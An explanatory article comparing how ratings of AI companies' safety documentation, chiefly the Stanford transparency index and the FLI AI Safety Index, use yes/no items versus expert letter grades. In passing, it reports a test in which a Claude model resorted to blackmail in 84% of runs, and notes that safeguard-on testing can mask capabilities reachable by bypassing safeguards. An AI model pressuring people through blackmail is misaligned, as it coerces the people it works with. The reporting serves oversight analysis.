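# Yes/no indicators and graded judgments in ratings of AI safety documentation

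## What does a rating of AI safety documents measure?

Companies that develop advanced AI models publish documents about what the models can do, how they were tested and how the company plans to address the risks. Several projects now rate these documents, or rate the companies based largely on them. The raters disagree about what makes a document good, so two ratings of the same company can measure different things.

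Most of the published material takes one of two forms. One is the *model report*, also called a model card or system card, which accompanies a particular model and covers its abilities, the tests the developer ran and the risks it found. For example, according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 includes a test for biological risk that used 52 laboratory protocols with three questions on each. OpenAI compared the model with 12 people who held PhDs and gave the 80th-percentile expert score, 36.4%, as a reference point.

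A *safety framework* is a published, company-wide policy on how a company will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models, including models it has not built yet. It typically covers the dangers the company watches for, the thresholds at which it will treat a model as dangerous, the safeguards it will then apply, the conditions for a pause and the people who decide. OpenAI calls its version a Preparedness Framework, Anthropic a Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Twelve companies published or updated such a document in 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

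Regulators read AI safety documents to learn whether a company meets its legal duties, and investors read them to learn what risks they are exposed to. Firms that build products on another company's model read them too, because they may inherit its faults. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) argues that governments and outside researchers need the evidence in model reports to avoid both too much caution and too little. Most of this publishing is still voluntary, but California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to release summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new frontier model. A developer risks a fine of up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) points out that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation.

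Few of these readers will work through the documents themselves. Twelve frameworks alone come to more than 100 pages, and model reports are technical. Hence the ratings, of which these are the main ones:

- The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, has scored what developers disclose since October 2023; Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, present the third edition, of December 2025.
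- The AI Safety Index, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, reached its fourth edition in July 2026 and consists of grades from outside experts.
- AI Lab Watch is a website on which Zach Stein-Perlman scores companies on safety; Stein-Perlman (2025), in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, announced the present version in May 2025.
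- AISafetyClaims.org, also by Stein-Perlman and last updated in September 2025, examines the claims companies make about the safety of their models.
- SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, rates safety frameworks, most fully in the December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues.
- STREAM, published in August 2025 by McCaslin and colleagues, is a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests that outsiders can also use to score model reports.
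- Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies in August 2025 on promises they had made to the US government.

### Indicators, scales and judgments

All of these projects divide their subject into *indicators*, smaller items that a grader either scores separately or weighs together with others. The latest Foundation Model Transparency Index has 100 indicators, the AI Safety Index has 37, and the study by Stelling and colleagues has 65.

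Graders using a *yes/no indicator* give a document a full point if it meets a stated condition and nothing if it does not. A *graded scale* has ordered levels in between, such as 0 to 100% or F to A. *Partial credit* is a middle option in which a document earns part of an item's points for meeting a minimum short of the full standard.

An *adequacy judgment* is a grader's verdict on whether what a document describes is good enough for its purpose. Both disclosure and adequacy can be rated with either yes/no items or letter grades, although the Foundation Model Transparency Index uses yes/no items for disclosure and the AI Safety Index uses letter grades for adequacy. The scale determines only how graders record their answers, and there are at least four different things they could be asked to find out.

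### Four things a rating may be after

Suppose that a model report contains this sentence, invented for the purpose:

> We tested the model for biological risks before release and judged them acceptable.

A grader may only check whether the report *mentions* the topic. If the item reads "the report mentions testing for biological risks before release", the sentence earns the point. This check is slightly useful, since a company that writes nothing about biology gives outsiders no claim to check.

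A more demanding grader looks at *reporting quality*, meaning how fully and clearly the report describes what the developer did. The checklist of McCaslin and colleagues shows how much the invented sentence leaves out. It does not specify which danger the tests concerned, and helping a novice copy a known pathogen is a different matter from helping an expert design a new one. It also omits the number of questions, who marked the answers, and which version of the model the developer tested. There is no score, margin of error, comparison with human experts, or description of *elicitation*, the effort testers made to bring out the most the model can do. The developer has given a conclusion ("acceptable") without the evidence for it, and without naming any result that would have led to the opposite conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues also want the report to state how long the developer had to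 interpret the results before deployment, and "before release" could mean three months or an afternoon.

Some of these gaps could change the meaning of the sentence. If the developer tested the model with its safeguards switched on, the model may have scored low because it refused to answer, even if it had the knowledge. The low score would then not show what users could get from the model by bypassing the safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues list this among the known faults of published results, and their checklist includes an item on which safeguards were active.

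A developer can have a legitimate reason to leave details out of a report, though, because some details of a biological test could help people who want to cause harm. For such cases, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show the sensitive material to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

Now suppose that the developer fills every gap. It reports that it used 40 multiple-choice questions of textbook biology and ran them once with the safeguards on, and it explains why it made no comparison with human experts. The reporting could earn high marks because the reader now knows what was done. The quality of the testing is a separate question, one of *adequacy*. A biologist might well judge these tests inadequate, because textbook questions are poor evidence of whether a model could talk someone through a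 failed experiment. McCaslin and colleagues say explicitly that their standard covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests.

Whether a risk is "acceptable" requires a separate adequacy judgment. Stelling and colleagues look in each framework for a *risk tolerance*, the most risk the company is willing to accept, which for biological weapons it might express as a number of deaths. Without a stated tolerance, they argue, the company sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, and outsiders have little to dispute. A grader could therefore find the tests excellent and still reject the decision to release.

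That leaves *conduct*, which is whether the company does what it says. For a model report, which mostly describes past events, this means checking that the description is true, for example that the tests took place before release and on the same model the public received. For a safety framework, which is mostly a set of promises, it means checking that the company keeps them. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which committed in its framework to share evaluation results and then released its model Grok 4 without a model report.

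Conduct is the hardest of the four to rate from documents because the company wrote them. The Future of Life Institute also draws on investigative journalism and a survey of the companies, but it concedes that it cannot verify individual claims and "must assume official reports are truthful". An auditor with access to the company's records, or an employee willing to speak, could do better.

A company that does well on one of the four has not necessarily done well on those before it. A company that tested its models superbly but published only the invented sentence would do badly on reporting quality. It would deserve full marks for adequacy, but raters could not see the work to award them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their own scores may underrate companies with strong internal practice and sparse documents, and overrate those with detailed commitments and poor follow-through.

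The AI Safety Index has a set of indicators on whistleblowing (employees reporting wrongdoing) that separates three of the four quite clearly. One covers how accessible and complete the company's published whistleblowing system is. Another rates the policy against international best practice. A third covers the company's record, including past incidents and whether staff feel able to raise safety concerns. A company could publish a good policy in full and still retaliate against an employee who uses it.

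### The scale is a separate choice

Any of the four can go with either kind of scale. The items below all concern safety testing and, like the sentence above, are invented.

| What the item measures | As a yes/no item | On a graded scale |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | Does the report mention tests for biological risks? | How many of ten listed risks does the report mention? |
| Reporting quality | Does the report give the number of questions, the model version and the score? | How much of the listed detail does the report give, from 0 to 100%? |
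| Adequacy | Were the tests strong enough to support a release? | How strong were the tests, from F to A? |
| Conduct | Did the company run the tests before release, as its framework requires? | Over its last ten releases, how often did it do so? |

Most cells in this table have real examples. Stelling and colleagues score companies' frameworks on a seven-level scale from 0 to 100%. The percentages measure how fully a framework describes the required processes and how firmly the company commits to them ("we will" earns more than "we may consider"). Some of the level descriptions read like judgments of quality; at 90%, for example, the company's approach shows "mastery of the subject". But the scorers had only the text of the framework to go on, and the study states in its limitations section that it assesses the presence of commitments, not their quality. A company could therefore score well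 for defining danger thresholds even if it set them too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

Letter grades can also depend a good deal on what companies disclose. In the AI Safety Index, one indicator records which companies returned the institute's survey, and another covers how openly companies share their elicitation methods. The experts weigh such indicators alongside others about what a company does in practice, then give a single letter grade for the whole domain.

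Stein-Perlman gives percentages on AI Lab Watch but wrote in the announcement, "I don't feel great about the numbers", and described the site as mostly a collection of information. One commenter asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% meant. It is fair to ask this of any graded scale whose levels have no written definition. Replying to another commenter, Stein-Perlman defended the numbers as informative and better than any substitute then available.

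Yes/no items vary just as much in what they require. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a developer can earn one point by disclosing who supplied its computing power. Another point requires disclosing the code and prompts that would let outsiders reproduce its risk evaluations, which takes far more work and is more useful to a sceptic. Wan and colleagues also made some conditions stricter in 2025 without changing the scale. For example, a developer could previously meet the item on capabilities with "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities", but must now list the capabilities it specifically trained for in the later stages of training.

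A yes/no item can contain a judgment of adequacy. Wang and colleagues used companies' own public documents to judge their conduct, specifically whether they had kept their promises to the White House. One promise was to empower "trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with harmful uses of a product. To earn the point, a company had to identify such a team, and its documents had to indicate that the team had adequate resources, the authority to address risks, or both. Someone has to decide what "adequate" means before recording a 1 or a 0.

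Wang and colleagues chose yes/no items partly to reduce this sort of subjectivity, though they concede that the format is "potentially reductive". Some subjectivity remained. Two of them scored every item independently and initially agreed on 363 of 480 scores, or about 76%, compared with the roughly 50% expected if both had tossed coins. They attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments and to differences in how detailed the companies' documents were.

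## How does yes/no scoring work in the Foundation Model Transparency Index?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index consists of 100 yes/no questions about what a company discloses, and a company earns one point for each yes. A *foundation model* is a large AI model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that people can adapt to many uses. The index is based at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), and its researchers score each company on one flagship model.

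In the 2025 edition, 34 of the indicators concern what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and paid human labour. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and the tests for them, and 36 concern its use after release. All count equally, so a developer can earn three points for disclosing the energy use, carbon emissions and water use of training, but only one for testing the model for risks before release and publishing the results.

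### Two questions about risk

Each indicator has a name, a short definition, notes on what earns the point, and an example answer that would earn it. The table shortens two of the five risk indicators from Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which covers the model Claude 4.

| | Risks taxonomy | Risks evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | "Are the risks considered when developing the model disclosed?" | Did the developer evaluate the model's risks before release and publish the results when it released the model? |
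| Notes | Risks are possible bad outcomes of deploying and using the model, including those that stem from its limitations or unreliability. Developers may define them in their own way. The point requires "a complete list of risks considered", even if some do not show up in the final model. | The results must contain "precise quantifications of the model's behavior" for the risks in the developer's own taxonomy. The point requires clear evaluations of most of those risks. |
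| Example answer | Misinformation, harassment, cybersecurity, design of bioweapons, revealing personal information | Success rates of attacks from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests: misinformation 0.02, harassment 0.01, cybersecurity 0.10, bioweapons 0.12, personal information 0.02 |
| Anthropic's score | 1 | 1 |

For the second point, the scorers had many results from Anthropic's model report. These included trials of how much the model helps people acquire biological weapons, 39 cybersecurity challenges (it solved 22), and a test in which it resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs. Wan and colleagues report that IBM earned the same point. Its answer gave seven scores from a single benchmark, ATTAQ, such as 0.87 for deception.

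A reader worried about severe risks would learn far more from Anthropic's answer. But both answers meet the notes, which require only clear, precise results on most of the listed risks. The score doesn't depend on how hard the tests were or how much effort the testers put into elicitation.

The developer also chooses which risks to list. Under the notes' wording, a company that names three risks and measures two has covered most of them, while one that names twelve and measures six has not, even though it has tested three times as many. Wan and colleagues caution that companies' lists may be narrower than those of researchers, policymakers or civil society.

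### From answers to a score

For the 2025 edition, the team invited 23 companies to report on themselves, and seven did so: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. Each had four weeks to answer all 100 questions and could request up to two more weeks. Most of the others declined or did not respond. One company replied that it does not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy.

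The team considered six of the remaining companies too important to leave out, so it compiled its own reports on Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. It searched the companies' websites, model reports, research papers and regulatory filings, but excluded press coverage because the companies might not have confirmed it.

Two team members then scored every indicator independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion. Agreement was higher than the 76% that Wang and colleagues reached on the vaguer White House commitments, probably in part because the Stanford index has detailed notes.

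Next, the team sent each company its draft scores, with a written justification for each. Companies had a week to send a first response, and many then exchanged long emails or met with the scorers. The team changed some scores from 0 to 1 based on these responses, then finalized the scores and added them up.

### Results from 2023 to 2025

| Edition | Companies scored | Who prepared the reports | Average score | Highest score |
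|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The index team | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | The companies (7) and the index team (6) | 41 | 95 |

IBM's 95 is the highest score in the history of the index. Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66) came next. All three companies sell mainly to other businesses. The best-known developers scored much lower, with Anthropic at 46, Google at 41, OpenAI at 35 and Meta at 31. xAI and Midjourney shared last place with 14. Wan and colleagues disclose that the Stanford centre has partnerships with IBM and Google, and say these had no effect on the scoring.

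As of July 2026, the latest edition on the index's official page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), was from December 2025. Wan and colleagues expect developers to disclose more about their training data by the next edition, because European Union law now requires them to publish a summary of it.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the 2025 results. The average score fell by 17 points, but much of the drop comes from changes in the index. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The index's team wrote 55 new ones and made the other 36 by rewording, splitting or merging old ones.

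The set of companies also changed. Four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged under 22 points, which lowered the overall average. Based on the published changes, the nine companies scored in both years fell by an average of only five or six points. Even that smaller fall is based on answers to two largely different sets of questions, and two of the nine, Anthropic and Mistral, had stopped writing their own reports between the two years. Some individual scores moved much more than the average, with IBM gaining 31 points and Mistral losing 37.

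Some of the decline is still real, and individual disclosures are better evidence of it than the averages are. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (word fragments), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power. A year later neither company gave the equivalent information for its new model. Meta still named the type of chip it used for training but no longer said how many it used.

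### Stricter wording

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that earlier editions gave companies points for disclosures that were not useful. Their example is a developer that describes its language model as capable of "text generation", which is true of every language model. That description could meet the old item on capabilities but not the new one, which requires the developer to disclose the capabilities it deliberately trained for.

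Anthropic did not earn this point. Its answer described a model trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, mentioned a mode for longer reasoning, and referred to the published principles Anthropic uses in training. The scorers found that none of this specified which capabilities Anthropic had trained for. Seven of the 13 companies earned the point.

The item is still worth either one point or none, but a stricter yes/no item contains a judgment of quality. The researchers decide what kind of description is worth having when they write the item, once for all companies and before anyone has read their answers. Companies can read the standard beforehand and dispute it, and two scorers are less likely to apply it differently. Agreement between scorers was about 85% in both earlier editions, so the tighter wording may have helped, although the example answers, also new in 2025, could have too.

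A strict item can also hide differences between companies. To earn the point for "basic model properties", a developer must disclose the model's inputs, outputs, size, components and architecture. Anthropic disclosed its model's inputs and outputs but not its size or architecture, so it received 0, the same score as a company that had disclosed nothing. It objected that it should receive the point or the item should be split into parts. Splitting the item would give a fairer picture of Anthropic, but it would make basic properties worth up to five points out of 100.

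Careful wording does not remove all judgment from the scoring. The item on testing capabilities asks only for "any clear, but potentially incomplete, evaluation of multiple capabilities". According to its notes, the tests should relate to the capabilities in the developer's taxonomy, and the scorers had just decided that Anthropic had not provided an adequate taxonomy. They gave Anthropic the point anyway because it had published so many test results. This was sensible, but a stricter scorer could have used the same notes to refuse the point.

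The team also tightened the item on reproducible risk tests, which now requires the developer to publish code and prompts for all of its tests under an open-source licence. Anthropic had done so for some tests but withheld others. It said that publishing them could spread dangerous information, and that the questions might end up in a future model's training data and spoil the test. The scorers gave it 0, and only IBM earned the point. The item makes no exception for tests that are dangerous to publish, so a company that relies on public benchmarks can meet it far more easily than one that runs its own tests on biological weapons.

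### Points for information held by someone else

A company that rents its computing power may not know how much electricity its training run consumed. Under the 2025 rules, it can still earn the points for energy use, carbon emissions and water use if it states what information it lacks and why. A developer can also earn the point for payments to the owners of licensed data by stating that its contracts forbid disclosure. Wan and colleagues explain that the new rules came partly out of conversations with companies.

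Anthropic earned none of these points because it called the information proprietary. For licensed data, the scorers noted that the company had not claimed to be bound by a contract. A company that does not give the information may therefore earn the point only if it is unable to give it.

This is fairer to small developers and somewhat useful to outsiders, because a regulator who wants the energy figure learns to ask the cloud provider. But the same score can now reflect two very different levels of knowledge. For example, Writer earned all five points for data on how people use its model. Yet Wan and colleagues report that no company gave detailed figures on how much its models are used, and that Writer and IBM both said they lacked information from the businesses that deploy their models. Someone who saw only Writer's perfect score would probably expect more data.

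### What earns a company more points

The index has led companies to disclose new information. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) scored companies for a second time on the original 100 indicators. This time the team asked companies to submit reports, which could include information they had never made public. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, these disclosures made up about half of their points.

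The 2024 reports record whether each answer was new, so readers can see what information the exercise added. For example, Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024) lists the 2.5 trillion tokens of training data behind IBM's Granite model as already public. Because the questions had not changed, the rise in the average from 37 to 58 is easier to interpret than the later fall. Much of the rise came from new information, though some of it was minor. For instance, several companies earned points by clarifying that they had not used human labour to create training data.

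Other disclosures were more substantial. In 2025 IBM estimated that its Granite 3 8B model had cost $10 million to build and gave a breakdown. Outsiders find such costs very hard to estimate. Wang and colleagues had found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing by the end of 2024 on how they protect their models from theft, despite having promised the White House to act on it. Wan and colleagues found adequate disclosures on this from 8 of their 13 companies, partly because the index prompted some companies to write them. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures are not a clean before-and-after comparison.

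Companies can also raise their scores by responding to the scorers. In 2025 the average company clarified, corrected or updated its answers on 18.9 indicators after seeing its draft scores, which gained it 9.71 points. The average before this stage was therefore about 31. AI21 Labs gained the most, 19 points. Some of these gains reflect new disclosures, while others may only mean that a company pointed the scorers to information it had already disclosed.

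Preparing a report is associated with an even bigger difference in scores. The seven companies that wrote their own averaged 54 points, and the six whose reports the team compiled averaged 25. This may be because secretive companies are also less willing to fill in a questionnaire. To check this, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators based on inherently public information, such as released model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) or a log of changes, which the team could find without a company's help. Companies that wrote their own reports still did better on these, but only by 4.6 points to 3.5. The much wider gap in the full scores suggests that writing the report itself matters a good deal.

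IBM followed the Index team's example answers most closely, using their format for nearly all of its own. A shared format makes answers easy to compare and score, but the examples also give companies a model to imitate, whatever their practices. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM.

### A trial of an AI agent

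When the team compiles a report, a 0 may mean that the company disclosed nothing or that the team missed what it disclosed. A 2025 trial gives some idea of how often the team misses information. The researchers built an AI agent on Anthropic's Claude 4 and had it search for information on the same six companies alongside the human team. The agent could run up to ten web searches per indicator, restricted to the companies' own sites and pages, and could read any PDFs it found.

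On average, the agent missed information that the humans had found on 8 indicators per company, but found additional information on 13. The additions outnumbered the misses for five of the six companies, and Alibaba had 16 of each.

The agent did best on what happens after release, where it added information on nearly 9 indicators per company and missed it on fewer than 3. On training data and computing power, it missed information on nearly 3 indicators and added almost nothing. Wan and colleagues suggest that facts about training tend to be in a few long documents that someone has to read closely, while facts about policies and products are spread over many pages.

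The agent also returned a lot of irrelevant material that looked relevant, and the researchers often needed expert knowledge to tell the difference. A newer model might well make fewer of these errors. The researchers used the agent only to gather information and assigned every published score themselves.

The result counts slightly against the method, because experienced searchers who had written the questions themselves overlooked relevant material on about one indicator in eight. Not all of that material would have earned a point, but the first edition relied entirely on this kind of search, and its critics had complained about this weakness.

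### The EleutherAI critique

The most detailed criticism appeared on October 26, 2023, within days of the first edition, on the blog of EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that builds and releases open models. In *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) argued that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product. The four authors declared an interest, since all had worked on BLOOM-Z, one of the models in the index, or belonged to institutions that had.

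Some of their complaints were about errors. The scorers had marked BLOOM-Z down for not disclosing who owned the computers used to train it, although the research paper linked from the model's documentation contained this information. More than ten questions made no sense for a free research model, such as how users can appeal when the provider enforces its rules against them. The critics rescored BLOOM-Z and arrived at 85%, while the highest score for any company in the index that year was 54%. They weren't neutral, since BLOOM-Z was their own model, but the mistake about the computers is easy to check.

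A more basic objection was that a company can earn points without being transparent. GPT-4 scored 48 overall and earned half the points for its methods and basic properties, even though, in the critics' view, OpenAI had revealed nothing of substance about how it built the model. They called the index mostly a "pay-to-win game", in which a large company can hire staff to write something about each item without taking any of it seriously. They argued that writing about potential harm does not make a company transparent, any more than handing out leaflets on firearm injuries makes a gun seller transparent.

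The gun seller comparison is a good objection to the item that asks for a list of risks. It is a weaker one to the item on risk tests, because buyers can learn something about the product from a measured result that they could not learn from a general leaflet.

The EleutherAI critique also pointed out that several yes/no questions about one topic amount to an implicit graded scale. One question might be whether the developer tested for unintended harm, and the next whether outsiders could reproduce the test. The 2025 edition still has such sequences. Nine of the 13 companies disclosed a list of risks, four published results of risk tests when they released the model, and one made its tests reproducible. Together the three items separate companies better than any one alone. But the number of questions on a topic determines its weight, and the critics objected that the researchers had never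 discussed this effect.

The critique quotes two replies from the index team. The team answered the complaint that the index undervalued open models by saying that releasing a model's weights helps a developer earn points on six indicators. The critics countered that GPT-4, whose weights are secret, had earned five of those six. The team also said that a developer could earn the points for questions about user data by stating that it does not store or sell such data. The critics thought it unreasonable to penalise researchers for failing to deny things they had never done.

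The 2025 edition deals with several of these complaints, and Nathan Lambert, the critique's first author, was among the outside reviewers of its indicators. The new rule on information held by others helps developers who rent their computers, whom the critics had said the index penalised. The critics had also asked how much scores changed in discussions with companies, and Wan and colleagues now report the average gain. It has also become harder to earn points with general statements on the questions about basic properties. OpenAI, for example, earned none of the four points for information about its model o3. However, every indicator still counts equally, so a company earns one point for releasing its model's weights and one for publishing a roadmap of its future products.

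## How does an expert panel grade companies in the FLI AI Safety Index?

In the AI Safety Index, outside experts read a file of evidence on each company and give the company letter grades for how well it handles the risks of its models. Each expert decides how much each piece of evidence matters, rather than adding up points. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) compiles the evidence and chooses the experts. At the start of December, the latest edition listed on its home page was July's, called Summer 2026.

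### From evidence to grades

Future of Life Institute staff chose nine companies for this edition, mainly by their standing on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models. They also wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral, the leading European developer, is new to the index.

The staff then gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk Assessment (6 indicators) covers the tests a company runs for dangerous abilities and how far outsiders take part in them.
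- Current Harms (9) covers results on public safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents in which products hurt people, and military use.
- Safety Frameworks (4) covers the company's published framework, with criteria borrowed from SaferAI.
- Existential Safety (4) covers plans and research for keeping control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Part of the evidence comes from AI Lab Watch.
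- Governance and Accountability (4) covers the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information Sharing (10) covers openness about models and incidents, voluntary commitments, and the company's stance on regulation.

Most of the evidence is public, such as model reports, research papers, policies and news stories. The institute also sent each company 35 questions about things they seldom publish, such as their financial ties to outside testers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai answered.

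The staff sorted all this into grading sheets, with an entry for each company under each indicator. For example, under tests for dangerous abilities, the entry on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lists nine tests and other checks for biological risk, while the entry on Mistral's model reads "Not Mentioned". The sheets also summarise Chinese law. American companies often make voluntary promises where Chinese companies follow regulations or prepare for draft rules, and a reviewer who looked only for promises could mistake a lack of them for carelessness.

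Seven reviewers received the sheets in June. They include Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford; and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode. Reviewers graded only the domains that matched their expertise. They gave each company one letter grade per domain and could add written reasons.

Each domain has a short written grading scale. In Risk Assessment, an A requires "comprehensive, state-of-the-art evaluations" and strong independent review, a C means partial assessments with "little external input", and an F means no credible assessment. The institute calls these absolute standards, so reviewers should compare a company with the description, not its rivals. No company has to get an A, and in Existential Safety six of the nine got an F. But each description covers several things, so two careful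 reviewers could easily grade the same company differently. For example, a company with state-of-the-art tests and no external review would match the A description on testing and the D description on review.

The indicators within a domain have no fixed weights, so a reviewer can base the grade on a single indicator. The institute converts the letter grades to numbers on the American grade-point scale, where a B is 3.0, a B- is 2.7 and a C+ is 2.3. It averages the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averages the six domain scores.

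### The grades, and one of them recomputed

| Company | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
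| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | F (0.33) |

Anthropic's six letter grades are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3. They average 2.55, while the published score is 2.66.

The difference comes from rounding. The institute averages the exact domain scores, which the letters only approximate. It also seems to round down, since Anthropic's 2.66 is graded C+ (2.3) even though it is much closer to a B- (2.7). A domain average anywhere from 2.70 to 2.99 would likewise appear as a B-. Recomputing from the letters therefore gives too low a figure for all nine companies, by 0.06 (Google DeepMind) to 0.31 (Z.ai).

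A tiny change in score can lower a company's grade because of the rounding. OpenAI scored 2.31 in the Winter 2025 edition, according to the Future of Life Institute, and 2.28 in Summer 2026, so its grade fell from C+ to C. (The new edition still lists 2.28 as a C+ in one place.) One reviewer grading OpenAI a full letter higher in one domain would have been about enough to restore the C+, even in a domain that all seven reviewers graded. Alibaba Cloud's score fell by 0.11 points, several times as much as OpenAI's, but it kept its D-.

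### Yes/no items among the judgments

Some of the 37 indicators mostly record whether a company has done something. One is whether it has signed the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, voluntary guidelines that companies can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed. Meta declined, and the three Chinese companies have taken no public position. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and a strict yes/no item could not record this partial signing.

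On this item Mistral does as well as Anthropic and better than Meta, yet it received an F in five of the six domains. Another item covers the commitments companies made at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, which include publishing a safety framework. Mistral and Z.ai both signed, but neither has published one. One reviewer dismissed signatures like these as "generic and used only as a reference".

Reviewers for the AI Safety Index can give Mistral almost no credit for signing the Code, whereas a system with fixed points for each indicator would have given it full credit. Even if the reviewers weighted all the indicators in a domain equally, the signature would make up a tenth of the Information Sharing grade and a sixtieth of the overall score.

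Two other items in the same domain concern the institute's own projects. One records whether the company answered the institute's survey, and the other whether it has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that the institute had recruited public figures to sign this statement. Z.ai's chief executive is the only leader among the nine companies to have signed. Survey answers at least give outsiders more information, but a company could be entirely open about its models and still disagree with the ban.

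### Three questions about whistleblowing

Meta does quite differently on each of the index's three whistleblowing indicators.

The first, on how much of the policy is public, has three levels: nothing, fragments, and the full policy. Anthropic and OpenAI have published their full policies. Meta has published its harassment policy and a code of conduct that refers to a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy", but only the people covered by that policy can read it, so Meta seems to belong at the middle level.

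For the second, institute staff scored each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, most of them drawn from international standards. They also used the survey answers, so a company could score well without publishing its policy. Anthropic had the highest average, 5.7, followed by Google with 5.6, OpenAI with 5.4, Meta with 4.7 and xAI with 1.0.

Meta got 10 for listing the forms of retaliation it prohibits and 10 for protecting employees who report violations of its safety framework. The second score may rest on a procedure that Meta told the institute it was still developing. Meta got 0 on whether it states that non-disparagement agreements, in which people promise not to criticise the company, cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. This 0 is a useful warning, but it barely affects the average because it is one of 29 scores.

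The third indicator is about conduct. Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, with a $50,000 fine for each breach. The reviewers found Meta's record inconsistent with its policy, "brought down by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement" and by other cases of suppressing dissent. They gave Meta a D+ for governance.

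The first indicator shows only that Meta keeps part of its policy private. The second suggests a policy nearly as good as Anthropic's, and only the third shows how Meta treated a former employee who criticised it. That dispute is over a memoir, so it is weaker evidence of how Meta would treat an engineer who reported a dangerous model, but an engineer considering speaking up would probably still take note of it.

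### Reasons that a yes/no item would have missed

The reviewers' comments, which the Future of Life Institute summarises for each domain, contain details that a simple item would not record.

xAI's safety framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, so xAI would earn the point on an item that asked whether thresholds exist. The reviewers found some of them useful. But they noted that the framework gives nobody clear authority to decide what happens when a model crosses one, and that it provides for no advisory, audit or oversight body. They considered the thresholds "effectively non-binding" as a result.

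OpenAI would pass an item that asked whether outsiders tested its model before public release. But it told the institute that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The institute recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before it begins. By disclosing this, OpenAI gave the reviewers something specific to criticise. Some of the other companies may have done the same or worse, but none disclosed how its external tests related to internal use.

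Anthropic had promised to pause development unilaterally if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced this with a promise to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. A yes/no item for whether Anthropic has a safety framework would be marked "yes" before and after the change. One reviewer thought the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

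A yes/no item could have recorded any of these facts if someone had thought to ask. A person writing the item "Does the framework commit the company to pause regardless of what its competitors do?" would have needed to foresee that this promise was the one to watch, whereas a reviewer could react to the change once it had happened.

The letter grades do not show the retreat either. Anthropic's grade for its framework rose from C+ in the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's index to B- in the summer edition. The reviewers also praised the framework's detailed thresholds and its provisions for outside review, and these strengths may have outweighed the weaker promise. Alternatively, the critical reviewer may have been in the minority.

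### Hidden weights and grades

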